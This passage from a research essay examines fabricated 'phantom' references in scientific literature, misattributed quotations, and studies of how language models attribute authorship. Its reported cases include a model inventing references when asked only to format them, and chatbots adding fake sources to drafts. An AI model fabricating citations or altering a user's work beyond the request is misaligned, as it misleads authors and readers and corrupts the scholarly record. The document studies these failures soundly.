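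Part of this gap may come from how the team identified people. They gathered all the papers under each name and kept those close to the citing paper's subject, so two researchers with the same name and field could count as one very productive author. An invented author with a common name is especially likely to match a merged record like this. The team used the same procedure on the real references, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since real references name someone who worked on the subject.

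Papers with invented references also favoured prominent authors in their real references, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that models recommend famous researchers even when the recommended papers exist. But papers with invented references tend to come from newcomers. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those of matched papers. Newcomers may favour well-known researchers whether or not they use a model.

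People credited with papers that do not exist may never find out. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation involving her work. She was surprised that the editor contacted her, although she had already seen invented citations in her students' essays.

### Other counts

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of whether models reproduce published fabrications, also led a larger audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 as "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers". It covered open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works, they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers. Retraction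 Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These numbers are far lower than Zhao's. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao's rate for PubMed Central implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. Topaz's figure for early 2026 is 56.9 per 10,000. He discussed it in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

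Most of the gap probably comes from which references Topaz's team could check. They had 125.6 million, but HealthDay (2026) reports that they excluded the 23% without a PubMed identifier, the number that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to each article it indexes. A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so the team could catch a reference to one only if it carried another paper's number or one that led nowhere. Many references to nonexistent papers must have been among those they excluded. According to Practical Neurology, they estimated how many of their flags were correct but not how many fabrications they missed. Their audit is better evidence of the trend than of the total. They also couldn't determine the cause, and mention careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

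The weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University's Data School found a similar rise when they examined more than 136,000 articles. Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* reports that in 2023 one article in 1,400 cited a nonexistent paper, and in 2026 one in 200 did.

Smaller studies allow more checking by hand. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences and found no phantom references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 papers. None of those papers acknowledged using AI for references, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use. Han, Manoharan and colleagues, in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, examined more than 3,200 papers from 2023 to 2025, mostly on AI in education, and found 69 with at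 least one reference that they couldn't verify.

The lack of phantom references in the 2021 proceedings suggests that people seldom invented references unaided, at least in that field. Zhao's baseline can't show how often they did, because it combines nonexistent papers cited by people with real works that the search failed to find.

The number of fabricated citations may eventually fall. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, found that recent models rarely fabricate citations in response to prompts that yielded 55% fake citations in 2023. But papers take months to appear, and not everyone uses the newest models. The biomedical and Dutch rates were still rising in 2026.

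### One phantom many times, or many phantoms once

For misprints, the ratio of distinct errors to total errors, D/T, gave a rough measure of copying. The phantom Van der Geer reference has 398 citations, so its ratio is 1/398. If each phantom reference invented by a model appeared in only one paper, the ratio would be 1.

Models' phantom references are likely to be near that end of the scale, because sampling involves chance and even the same request can produce different titles. When Topaz and colleagues asked models to fill in fabricated references from published papers, the models usually invented different ones.

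However, no audit has measured how often the same invented reference recurs, and Zhao's method misses those that recur most. In their Google Scholar check, Zhao and colleagues counted a work as real if it had an entry with at least three citations, even when the work itself was missing, or if its title appeared in at least three records. This rule avoids counting real but obscure works, such as old books that exist only in print, as invented. But it would also count Van der Geer as real, along with any model's invention that enough papers had repeated. A looser rule requiring only two citations showed much the same rise over time, but it also accepts copied references to works that don't exist.

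Anyone cleaning up the literature can find nearly every paper that cites Van der Geer with a single search for the title. Each phantom that appears only once needs a separate lookup, and finding one doesn't help find the next.

### How a phantom might spread

Many researchers fear a loop in which a model invents a reference, an author cites it in a published paper, a search engine lists it, and later authors and models treat the listing as proof that the work exists and cite it again.

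The beginning of this loop is well documented. In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers and asked it to turn them into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it produced matched nothing in public databases. As with the Anthropic footnote, the authors had asked only for formatting, but the model changed which works they cited.

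Other authors picked up nonexistent references while using AI to find more sources or revise a draft. Several Dutch researchers said they had asked a chatbot questions such as whether they had overlooked an important paper. A psychologist told Retraction Watch (2026) that her AI tools added invented sources each time she refined a draft. She deleted some and kept others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find, and then submitted the wrong version. Topaz himself told 林 that a chatbot had added a fake reference to a commentary he was polishing, and that he missed it despite checking his citations, but the journal's editor caught it.

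When Google Scholar finds a reference that it can't match to a document, it may create an entry for the work from the reference alone, even if the work doesn't exist. Aaron Tay points out that such an entry collects citations like any other, and that its details can spread to library catalogues and reference managers. He thinks Google Scholar probably waits until several papers cite a work before creating an entry for it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such entries.

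Zhao and colleagues found that references traceable only through other papers' citations have become much more common since 2024 in all four archives. This shows that phantoms are getting into search results, but not that people are copying them from there. A single mention was enough for a reference to count, and the team warns that Google Scholar may have picked up some phantoms only from the paper that first cited them.

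Bienz and colleagues found that one of their 38 phantom references even had a matching document on ResearchGate, a networking site where anyone can upload papers. Its figures were empty, and it had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The same profile has since added 40 similar papers. Bienz and colleagues don't say who was behind it.

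Evidence that later authors copy models' inventions is weaker. The best candidate is a nonexistent paper credited to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, who had published together on related topics. It had 43 citations in Google Scholar when Tay looked into it. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. If those dates are right, a person probably created the reference, perhaps by merging two real papers. Tay cautions that the citing papers are of such poor quality that their dates may be wrong.

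It is also unclear how the nonexistent paper reached 43 citations. Some authors may have copied the reference from a reference list or Google Scholar, and some may have got it from a chatbot that had found it on the web. Models may also have invented similar references that Google Scholar then merged with it. Tay considers all of these likely but can't say how much each contributed.

A second hint comes from the Lancet audit. The University of Eastern Finland states that other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews. In his interview, Topaz instead says that other papers keep citing the articles that contain the fabrications. Citing such an article may spread a badly supported claim, but it doesn't repeat the fabricated reference.

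Models can repeat a phantom that they find while searching. The free version of ChatGPT told Tay that the Williamson and Piattoeva phantom was real, based on a web page that cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a post in which the supposed authors said so, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. This was one person's informal test of one phantom, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

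Whether models also learn phantoms in training is still speculation. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models could learn invented references, because developers train models on the open-access papers that now contain them. Topaz's test gave little sign of this, but it used fabrications that may each have appeared in only one paper. An older, much-repeated phantom would be a better test. Tay suggests checking whether models produce known historical phantoms more often than their frequency in the literature would predict. The Van der Geer reference, cited more than 500 times before ChatGPT existed, is an obvious one to try.

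## Misattributed quotations and credit that goes to famous names

People repeat quotations much as they copy references, but usually without giving a title, year or page number. You can check a doubtful reference by looking for the paper, whereas checking whether Mark Twain made a joke means searching everything he wrote and everything anyone reported him saying.

Gregory F. Sullivan, a former researcher in the computer science department at Johns Hopkins University, traces the origins of quotations under the pen name Garson O'Toole. He started the website Quote Investigator in about 2010. In his 2017 book, *Hemingway Didn't Say That*, he proposes ten mechanisms by which sayings are attributed to the wrong person.

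### How a saying gets the wrong speaker

Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain*, a reprinted *New York Times* article, lists all ten:

- Textual proximity: a famous person's name or picture appears near the words, and a reader takes that person for the speaker.
- Ventriloquy: someone sums up a famous person's ideas so aptly that later readers take the summary for the person's own words.
- Synthesis and streamlining: people simplify a saying as they repeat it.
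- Proverbial wisdom: a saying becomes a proverb because nobody knows its source.
- Real-world proximity: the credit goes to someone with a connection to the true author.
- Similar names: the credit goes to someone whose name resembles the true author's.
- Concoction: someone makes the quotation up, deliberately or not.
- Historical fiction: a character based on a real person says the words in a film or novel, and people credit the real person.
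- Capture: a famous person repeats the words of someone less well known and gets the credit.
- Host: a person is so famous that sayings attach themselves to the name, as with Twain and Albert Einstein.

Several mechanisms can contribute to the misattribution of a single saying. People credit Anton Chekhov with the remark that any idiot can face a crisis, but day-to-day living wears you out. O'Toole traced it to the 1954 film *The Country Girl*, in which Bing Crosby says, "Just about anybody can face a crisis. It's that everyday living that's rough." In 1971 Peter Bauland and William Ingram, the editors of a drama textbook, printed the punchier version with the word "idiot". They said that Clifford Odets had written the screenplay, and in the same sentence they called him the chief American heir to Chekhov's tradition. Odets wrote the play the film was based on, but George Seaton wrote the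 screenplay, and O'Toole now credits him with the line. The earliest text O'Toole found that credits Chekhov is from 1981.

These dates show the order of events, but not why someone wrote "Chekhov" in 1981. That person may have misread the textbook or thought the line sounded like Chekhov. *Request for Modern Examples of Misquotation* (Landau, 2015) quotes a message in which O'Toole himself described his mechanisms as "conjectural".

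Deliberate forgery seems to be uncommon. TeleRead (2017) quotes O'Toole's book, where he says that forgery is hard to prove and that most of the errors he studied began as accidents. WGBH (2017) also finds that most misattributions weren't meant to deceive, although people have invented Lincoln quotations for political ends, such as opposing Prohibition or supporting workers' rights.

### From Orwell to "rough men"

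George Orwell never wrote that people sleep peacefully in their beds only because "rough men stand ready to do violence on their behalf", though many people credit him with the line. The Orwell Society's *Did George Orwell Say* (2026) gives the two closest passages in his work. In a 1942 essay on Rudyard Kipling, he wrote that Kipling saw that men can be highly civilised only while less civilised men guard and feed them. In "Notes on Nationalism" (1945), he wrote that pacifists can "abjure" violence only because others commit it for them.

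Neither passage mentions beds or rough men. Mullins (2010), in *Rough men stand ready*, found both details in a sentence by the columnist Richard Grenier in *The Washington Times* of 6 April 1993, which begins "As George Orwell pointed out". The history site Professor Buzzkill notes that Grenier did not put the words in quotation marks, so he probably meant to summarise Orwell. *National Review* repeated the sentence in 1997, and the columnist George Will then used it too.

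Langworth writes in *D-Day +79* that other people credit the line to Churchill or Kipling. The attribution to Kipling may come from Orwell's 1942 essay, which presents the idea as Kipling's.

Grenier's sentence fairly paraphrases Orwell, so it wasn't a false attribution when he wrote it. A later writer mistook his words for Orwell's, and everyone who copied that writer repeated the error. Even people who correct misquotations can misquote the original. Professor Buzzkill appears to give the 1945 remark with "endure violence" where the Orwell Society has "committing violence", which changes its meaning.

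### Drift towards famous names

Credit for the "rough men" line passed from a newspaper columnist to a much more famous writer. The British quotation researcher Nigel Rees calls this "Churchillian drift". Geary's *What is Churchillian Drift?* quotes Rees's definition, in which the originator of a saying is "elbowed to one side and replaced by someone more famous". The definition comes from an August 2009 *Forbes* article, according to A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift*, but Rees had coined the term long before.

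The scholar Fred Shapiro uses the term "quote magnets" for people who are wrongly credited with quotations. GOOD notes that even respected books of quotations contain such errors. One misattributed line is the joke that if you don't like the weather in New England, you should wait a few minutes. Yale Alumni Magazine found a version in *The Washington Post* of 4 March 1934 that names no author and is about the weather in Washington. Ten years later the humorist Bennett Cerf printed the New England version in a book and credited Mark Twain.

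A famous name can also make a saying work better. O'Toole says in MPR News' *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)* (2017) that people are ready to laugh once they hear that a line is Twain's. Language models learn from text by people who had this reason to prefer Twain, even though the reason doesn't apply to the models themselves.

The evidence for Churchillian drift consists of individual cases. Richard Langworth, who has edited four books of authentic Churchill quotations, estimates in Smithsonian Magazine that at least 80 famous sayings credited to Churchill may not be his. No comparable estimate exists for famous people's sayings that were later credited to obscure people. Such cases would also be hard to find, because people investigate sayings credited to someone they have heard of. A collection of investigated sayings would therefore overrepresent famous names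 even if credit moved equally often in both directions.

Two similar ideas come from the study of science. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that lesser-known scientists made independently. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. His evidence came largely from interviews with Nobel laureates, and other researchers have since tested the idea with citation records. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, partly as a joke, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Stigler's law is an exaggeration based on historical examples. The Matthew effect has the most systematic evidence of the three ideas, but that evidence concerns scientific credit, not quotations.

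People who know about these effects can still add to them. In Quanta Magazine's *Einstein's Parable of Quantum Insanity*, a columnist discusses the saying that insanity is doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results. Nobody has found it in Einstein's work. The columnist mentions that the Matthew effect may explain why people credit Einstein, but still credits him to make the column more interesting.

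### When the famous name is the best guess

Famous people can get credit for other people's lines even when everyone guesses sensibly. Suppose a line fits two authors equally well in style and subject, but one is 20 times as prominent as the other. Assume for now that the prominent author also wrote 20 times as many such lines. Out of 441 of these lines, the prominent author wrote 420 and the other wrote 21.

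One strategy is to name the prominent author every time. This is right for 20 lines in 21, or 95%, and every error takes credit from the lesser-known author. Another strategy is to guess at random in proportion to prominence, naming the prominent author 20 times in 21. The chance of being right is then

(20/21)² + (1/21)² = 401/441 ≈ 91%

| Strategy | Right | Wrongly credited to the prominent author | Wrongly credited to the lesser-known author |
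|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the prominent author | 420 | 21 | 0 |
| Guess in proportion | 401 | 20 | 20 |

Guessing in proportion makes nearly twice as many errors, but the errors cancel out in the totals. The lesser-known author gets credit for 21 lines, the correct number, but did not write 20 of them.

More generally, let p be the share of lines that the prominent author wrote and q the share of guesses that name that author. The net share of credit that moves to the prominent author is

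(1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = q − p

Drift therefore occurs whenever guesses name the prominent author more often than that author's real share of the lines.

This matters because the more prominent author hasn't necessarily written more. If two authors wrote equally many lines but one gets 20 times as many mentions, p is 1/2. Someone who guesses in proportion to mentions has a q of 20/21, so they are right only half the time, and about 45% of all credit moves to the prominent author. Proportional guessing is fair only if the proportions match who wrote the lines, but how often a name appears in training data often reflects how much people talk about that author.

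A wrong guess about who wrote a line is a generated error if the guesser has no earlier text that names an author for it. Crediting the "rough men" line to Orwell is usually an inherited error, copied from earlier text. A model that learns its training text well may name Orwell confidently, because many writers have credited him with the line. Learning more about who wrote what reduces wrong guesses, but it reduces popular misattributions only if it includes the corrections.

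A test could show whether a model is repeating popular errors or only guessing from style and prominence. It would give the model sayings that people often wrongly credit to Twain, along with newly written lines that sound just as much like him. If the model is only guessing, it should name Twain about equally often for both. If it is repeating popular errors, it should name him more often for the old sayings.

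### How often models name the right speaker

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a test called AttriBench from a corpus of 500,000 quotations. They kept only quotations of 5 to 30 words and made two datasets. The first has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The second has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

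Fame would distort a simple comparison between these groups. In the original corpus, White men typically had about three times as many Google results as Black women. The team therefore measured each author's fame as

F = log₁₀(number of Google results for the author's name)

and matched each author in the smallest group with one author of similar fame from each of the other groups. They repeated the matching 100 times in random order and kept the best run. Matched authors still typically differed by a factor of two in their number of results, but the group averages differed by less than 1%.

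Google counts can include results for other people with the same name, so the team also counted how often each name appeared in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The two counts were strongly correlated, at 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.77 in the second.

Berman and colleagues then asked eleven models to name the author of each quotation without web access. They turned reasoning off, except in one model where they could only set it to low. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations in the first dataset and 22.6% in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well, and at least six of the other models scored below 10% on both. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

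Most failures were wrong names. In the first dataset, GPT-5.1 named the wrong person for about 60% of the quotations and gave no name for about 13%.

The low scores are less surprising given how rare many of the quotations are. The team searched Google for the exact words of 3,188 quotations, each with its author's name, and a typical search returned only a few dozen results.

All the models were more accurate for more famous authors, and this relationship was strongest in the best models. Models have probably learned famous authors' words better, but guessing by prominence would produce the same pattern. Berman and colleagues suggest that a model without an exact match may name someone who would plausibly have said it. People do the same when they attribute a line to Chekhov because it sounds like him.

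The sampling settings may have made prominent names even more likely. The team used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the differences between probabilities. It would raise the 20-to-1 odds in the two-author example to about 72 to 1. The team also sampled only from the most likely options that together made up 95% of the probability. If a model chose between the two authors in a single step, it would therefore name the prominent one every time.

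Fame doesn't fully explain the differences in how accurately models attribute authorship. In the first dataset, among authors matched for fame, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. In the second dataset, nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino and Asian authors.

In the Google searches, quotations by Black women appeared with their authors' names about as often as those by White men, so differences in how often models were trained on the exact quotation probably don't explain the gap. Berman and colleagues caution that their measure of fame is imperfect and that other differences between the quoted authors may remain.

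Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that careless citation credits famous figures at the expense of underrepresented scholars, and that models could make this worse. On AttriBench, models failed to credit some groups more often than others, which supports part of this argument. But Berman and colleagues don't report whom the models named in their wrong answers, so their results can't show that the credit went to more famous people. The audit by Zhao and colleagues did find that invented references favour prominent researchers.

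### Authors whom models leave out

A model can also fail to give credit by naming nobody. Berman and colleagues tested this by asking models to summarise the context of each quotation without asking who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named no author for 47% of the quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. Across all the models, the gap between these groups averaged 15 percentage points.

Some of these omissions may have occurred because the models lacked the information. To rule this out, the team repeated the test with the correct author in the prompt, along with the people who wrote four similar quotations. The models almost always named the right author when asked directly. When asked only for the context, Llama 4 Maverick still failed to name the right author for 15% of the quotations by White men and 26% of those by Black women. GPT-5.1 failed for less than 5% in every group of the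 first dataset, but in the second it failed for 4% of the quotations by White authors and 12% of those by Asian authors.

Leaving out an author is not a false attribution, and a summary doesn't always need a name. Berman and colleagues are concerned that models omit authors from some groups more often than others, but they don't treat omission as an error in itself. The problem is also easy to reduce when the model is given the author's name. Asking for the context and "the author if relevant" brought all the models close to perfect accuracy.

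### Whether the benchmark's own labels are right

A test of quotation attribution could contain misattributed quotations. Berman and colleagues checked 200 of the quotations in their test by hand and found two with the wrong author, or 1%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%. That wouldn't change the overall result, since the best models gave the wrong author or no author for nearly three quarters of the quotations.

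It is harder to know whether the checkers would recognise a popular misattribution. The paper doesn't explain how they confirmed the authors, and a web search for "rough men" would turn up many pages that credit Orwell.

The team also removed any quotation that the corpus listed under more than one author. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the sayings whose authorship people dispute. AttriBench therefore mainly tests whether models know who said something, and is a poor test of whether they repeat popular errors.

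### Where wrong credit goes

An older experiment, *T5 meets Tybalt* (Hicke and Mimno, 2023), did track whom a model wrongly credited. It fine-tuned T5, an early Google language model, to identify who wrote speeches from English plays of the 1500s and 1600s. The experiment used 253 plays by 23 playwrights, and the test speeches averaged only 28 words. The largest version of T5 correctly attributed 53% of new speeches from plays it had partly seen in fine-tuning and 33% of speeches from plays it had not seen in fine-tuning.

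When the model was wrong, it tended to name playwrights with many plays in the collection. The correlation between a playwright's number of plays and share of the false credits was 0.86. Two prolific playwrights, Thomas Heywood and James Shirley, received about a quarter of all false credits.

This doesn't by itself show that credit drifted towards them. Under proportional guessing, prolific authors would wrongly gain more speeches, but they would also lose more of their own. To measure drift, you would have to subtract the speeches each playwright lost from those he wrongly gained.

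Weaker models concentrated more of their errors on a few names. The smallest version of T5 gave 60.5% of its false credits to two playwrights, Heywood and Shakespeare. Simple statistical classifiers also concentrated their errors on a few names, so the tendency is not specific to language models.

Playwrights who are famous today didn't receive extra false credits. Shakespeare and Ben Jonson were wrongly credited with fewer speeches than their numbers of plays would predict. Hicke and Mimno suggest that T5's original training data included the two playwrights' work, which helped the model identify speeches that were not theirs.

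But plays that Shakespeare wrote with others showed the opposite pattern. T5 attributed more than half the speeches in each of eight such plays to him. For *The Two Noble Kinsmen*, which he wrote with John Fletcher, it credited 54% to Shakespeare and 8.5% to Fletcher. A simpler method based on word frequencies never credited Shakespeare with more than 25% of any of the eight plays. T5's training data probably listed the plays under Shakespeare's name alone, in which case the model reproduced that error. The Matthew effect also predicts that the more famous coauthor will get more of the credit for joint work, although here no one had to judge whose contribution mattered more.

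A benchmark from the same early period tested whether models repeat popular falsehoods. It had 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception, including a set on misquotations. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful, as you would expect if they had learned the popular errors better. But the scores cover all the questions, most of which aren't about quotations, and the models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Later models have had more chance to learn the corrections, which sites such as Quote Investigator publish online.

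### Recognising an author from the writing

Current models can often name an author without having seen the text before. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of possible authors, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and the record of who wrote each one had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised accuracy from 55% to 76%.

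Part of this skill comes from knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 new papers about language technology. When given five keywords and asked for two researchers who worked on the topic, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Giving it the title and abstract raised this to 53%. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right for 76% of the papers.

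These results don't contradict AttriBench, because they come from newer models that used reasoning, and the texts are usually much longer than a quotation. Fable 5.2 did better on longer texts, naming the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. A one-line joke contains far less evidence of style, so a model's answer can depend more on how prominent an author is.

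A model's exposure to an author's writing also matters. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 4% of stories by authors without a profile on Goodreads, a book-review site, and all of the stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity in that forum.

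More reasoning helped Fable 5.2 most on Reddit accounts that it rated a little familiar, where its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed just under 90%. AttriBench may therefore understate how well its models could have done with reasoning on, particularly for moderately famous authors.

Fable 5.2's reported confidence also gave some warning of its mistakes. When it reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more. By contrast, a person who repeats a popular misattribution may feel no doubt, because every source they have seen agrees.

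Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments. It was right every time for 25% of them, wrong every time for 63%, and gave the same answer in all five runs for 32.6%. The last figure includes the 25% it always got right, so it repeated one wrong answer for about 7.6% of comments, or roughly one in eight of those it always got wrong.

So the model usually didn't name the same wrong user each time for a given comment, which it would have done if it had always picked the most prominent candidate. It may still have been choosing among several prominent users, but Desai and colleagues don't report how well known the wrongly named people were.

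## References rebuilt from partial memory

Someone who half remembers a paper may fill in the rest with plausible details and end up citing a paper that nobody wrote. The best-documented case is "A Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval", which a number of computer scientists have cited as a 1975 paper by Gerard Salton, a leading figure in search technology. Dubin (2004), in *The Most Influential Paper Gerard Salton Never Wrote*, showed that no such paper exists and that people who cite it are usually confusing two articles Salton published that year.

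### The paper Salton never wrote

In the vector space model, a search system turns each document and each query into a list of numbers, one for each word. It treats each list as a direction in space and ranks documents higher the smaller their angle to the query. The phantom's title suggests that it introduced this idea. The real articles were more narrowly about how to choose the words for indexing a collection. Under their proposal, the best index words are those that make the documents less alike on average.

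| | First real article | Second real article | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | A theory of term importance in automatic text analysis | A vector space model for automatic indexing | A vector space model for information retrieval |
| Authors | Salton, Yang and Yu | Salton, Wong and Yang | Salton |
| Journal | *Journal of the American Society for Information Science* | *Communications of the ACM* | Either of the two |
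| Date | January–February 1975 | November 1975 | 1975 |

The phantom's title begins like the title of the *Communications* article. Some citations also name that journal, and if they give the right volume and pages, they refer to a real article under a wrong title. Others give the *Communications* article's title but the other article's journal. The two articles were easy to confuse because both open with the same diagram of documents as arrows in three-dimensional space.

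The words "information retrieval", which appear in neither title, name the whole field. People who cited the phantom paper wanted a source for a model of retrieval, not a method of indexing. A 1984 paper by Wong and Raghavan, which criticised Salton's model, may also have contributed. Dubin gives its title inconsistently, as "Vector Space Model for Information Retrieval: A Reevaluation" in his text but with "of" in place of "for" in his reference list.

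Dubin's explanation is that readers expected such a paper to exist. They credited Salton with the vector space model and assumed he had published it around 1975. But in 1975 Salton used vectors only to explain what his software computed. He first presented them as a general model of retrieval in 1979 and didn't describe that model fully until his 1989 book. Anyone looking for the founding paper would have found a 1975 paper with almost the right title.

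Even some colleagues who knew Salton's work well cited the phantom paper. It also appears in two papers from 1995 and 1996 that list him as a co-author. He died in August 1995, and Dubin doesn't blame him for the mistake.

Dubin infers the confusion from the wording of the references, so we don't know who made the mistake first or how many people copied it. An identical wrong title in several papers is normally good evidence of copying, but it is weaker evidence here because people who shared the same expectation could have independently altered the title in the same way.

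### Remembering something but not its source

Source memory is memory of where or from whom you learned something, and it can fail even when you still remember the content. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out an influential framework for how people work out the origins of their memories. An encyclopedia entry with the same title gives the example of telling a joke to the person you heard it from.

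According to this framework, people partly infer where a memory came from. They use cues such as how the memory looks and feels, and they consider which sources would be plausible. For example, someone may decide that they read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because the claim fits the paper's politics. This usually works, but it fails when the true source was unexpected.

Experiments on unconscious plagiarism show that people can lose track of a source within a single session. In a 1989 study by Brown and Murphy, groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category, such as birds. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and afterwards to add new ones that nobody had given. According to a summary by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of students claimed at least one item that wasn't theirs when recalling their own examples, and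 70% repeated at least one old item when adding new ones. Such errors made up only about 3–9% of responses. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) found substantially more of them when people solved word-search puzzles with a computer partner. The rate also depended on the delay before the test and on how well people had taken in the words.

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, tested what people do once they have forgotten a source. They showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands, half credible and half not. A label above each statement identified it as either an advertisement or a press release from an independent testing institute. The students rated each statement's credibility from −3 to +3, then spent about ten minutes memorising digits. In a surprise test, they saw the same statements without labels, mixed with 80 new ones. They rated the credibility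 of each statement, said whether they had seen it before and, if they thought they had, named its source.

At first, statements labelled as the institute's scored on average 0.57 points higher than those labelled as advertisements, but in the test the difference was only 0.23. Students who no longer remembered a label tended to attribute implausible statements to advertising and plausible ones to the institute.

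Bell and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. In simplified form, let d be the probability that someone remembers the source of a statement they recognise, and g the probability that they guess "advertisement" if they don't. Then

P(answers "advertisement", if it was one) = d + (1 − d)g

P(answers "advertisement", if it came from the institute) = (1 − d)g

When d is 0, both probabilities equal g, so the answer depends entirely on what seems plausible. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reviews evidence that expectations change how people guess but not their ability to remember the source. It also reports that people who have forgotten a source tend to guess in proportion to how often each source went with that kind of item. Guessing this way gives a prominent author most of the credit for an unfamiliar line.

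People also combine parts of separate memories. Martin-Ordas and Smulders (2015), in *Merging of long-term memories in an insect*, give the example of someone who studies the words "inside" and "consult" and later believes that "insult" was on the list. Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition*, describe this error and another, in which people who study "bed", "rest" and "tired" falsely remember "sleep". The Salton phantom resembles both errors because its title and journal can come from different articles, and the phrase "information retrieval" fits the subject but was in neither title.

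These experiments use single words or short statements and usually test memory within the hour, whereas a scholar may misremember a paper years after reading it. They show that memory can produce such blends, but not that it produced Salton's.

### What GPT-4.1 recalled of 100 papers

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. The model had no web access. The prompt told it to return only structured records but let it leave a field blank if unsure. Niimi looked up all 100 papers in Google Scholar. Fifteen records were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing.

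*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi's longer analysis of the same records, examines how accuracy depends on citation count, used as a stand-in for training frequency. Software scored how closely each generated record matched the real one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For 81 records of real papers (two fewer than the counts above imply), the score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). The fitted line was

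similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

so a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher.

Niimi also reports two citation thresholds. The first is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores after rescaling them from 0 (the worst record) to 1 (the best). The midpoint is at ln(citations) = 2.360/0.523 ≈ 4.51, or about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model begins to shift from composing references to recalling them. The second is 1,248 citations, beyond which Niimi says the model recalls records almost word for word.

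The second threshold is much less firm than it sounds, because it is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group with near-perfect scores. Several papers with far more citations scored lower, including one with 12,218 citations that scored 0.816. The data better support a gradual improvement in recall than a point at which it becomes reliable.

A separate comparison exaggerates the effect of citations. Niimi split all 100 records at the median of 818 citations and scored each 2 if correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if invented. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so all 17 invented records must be in the less-cited group. The averages imply that 12 of the 49 records in the more-cited group were completely correct, compared with 3 of the 34 records of real papers in the less-cited group. Records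 of well-cited papers were still more often correct, but most of the difference in averages comes from the invented records.

### Which details survive

Among the 68 partly wrong records, the model began to get titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than it did co-authors and journals. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in all kinds of text, while full author lists, volumes and page numbers rarely appear outside bibliographies. Part of the advantage for titles comes from the method, though, because Niimi mainly used the title to decide whether a paper existed. A record with the right authors and an unrecognisable title would usually have counted as invented.

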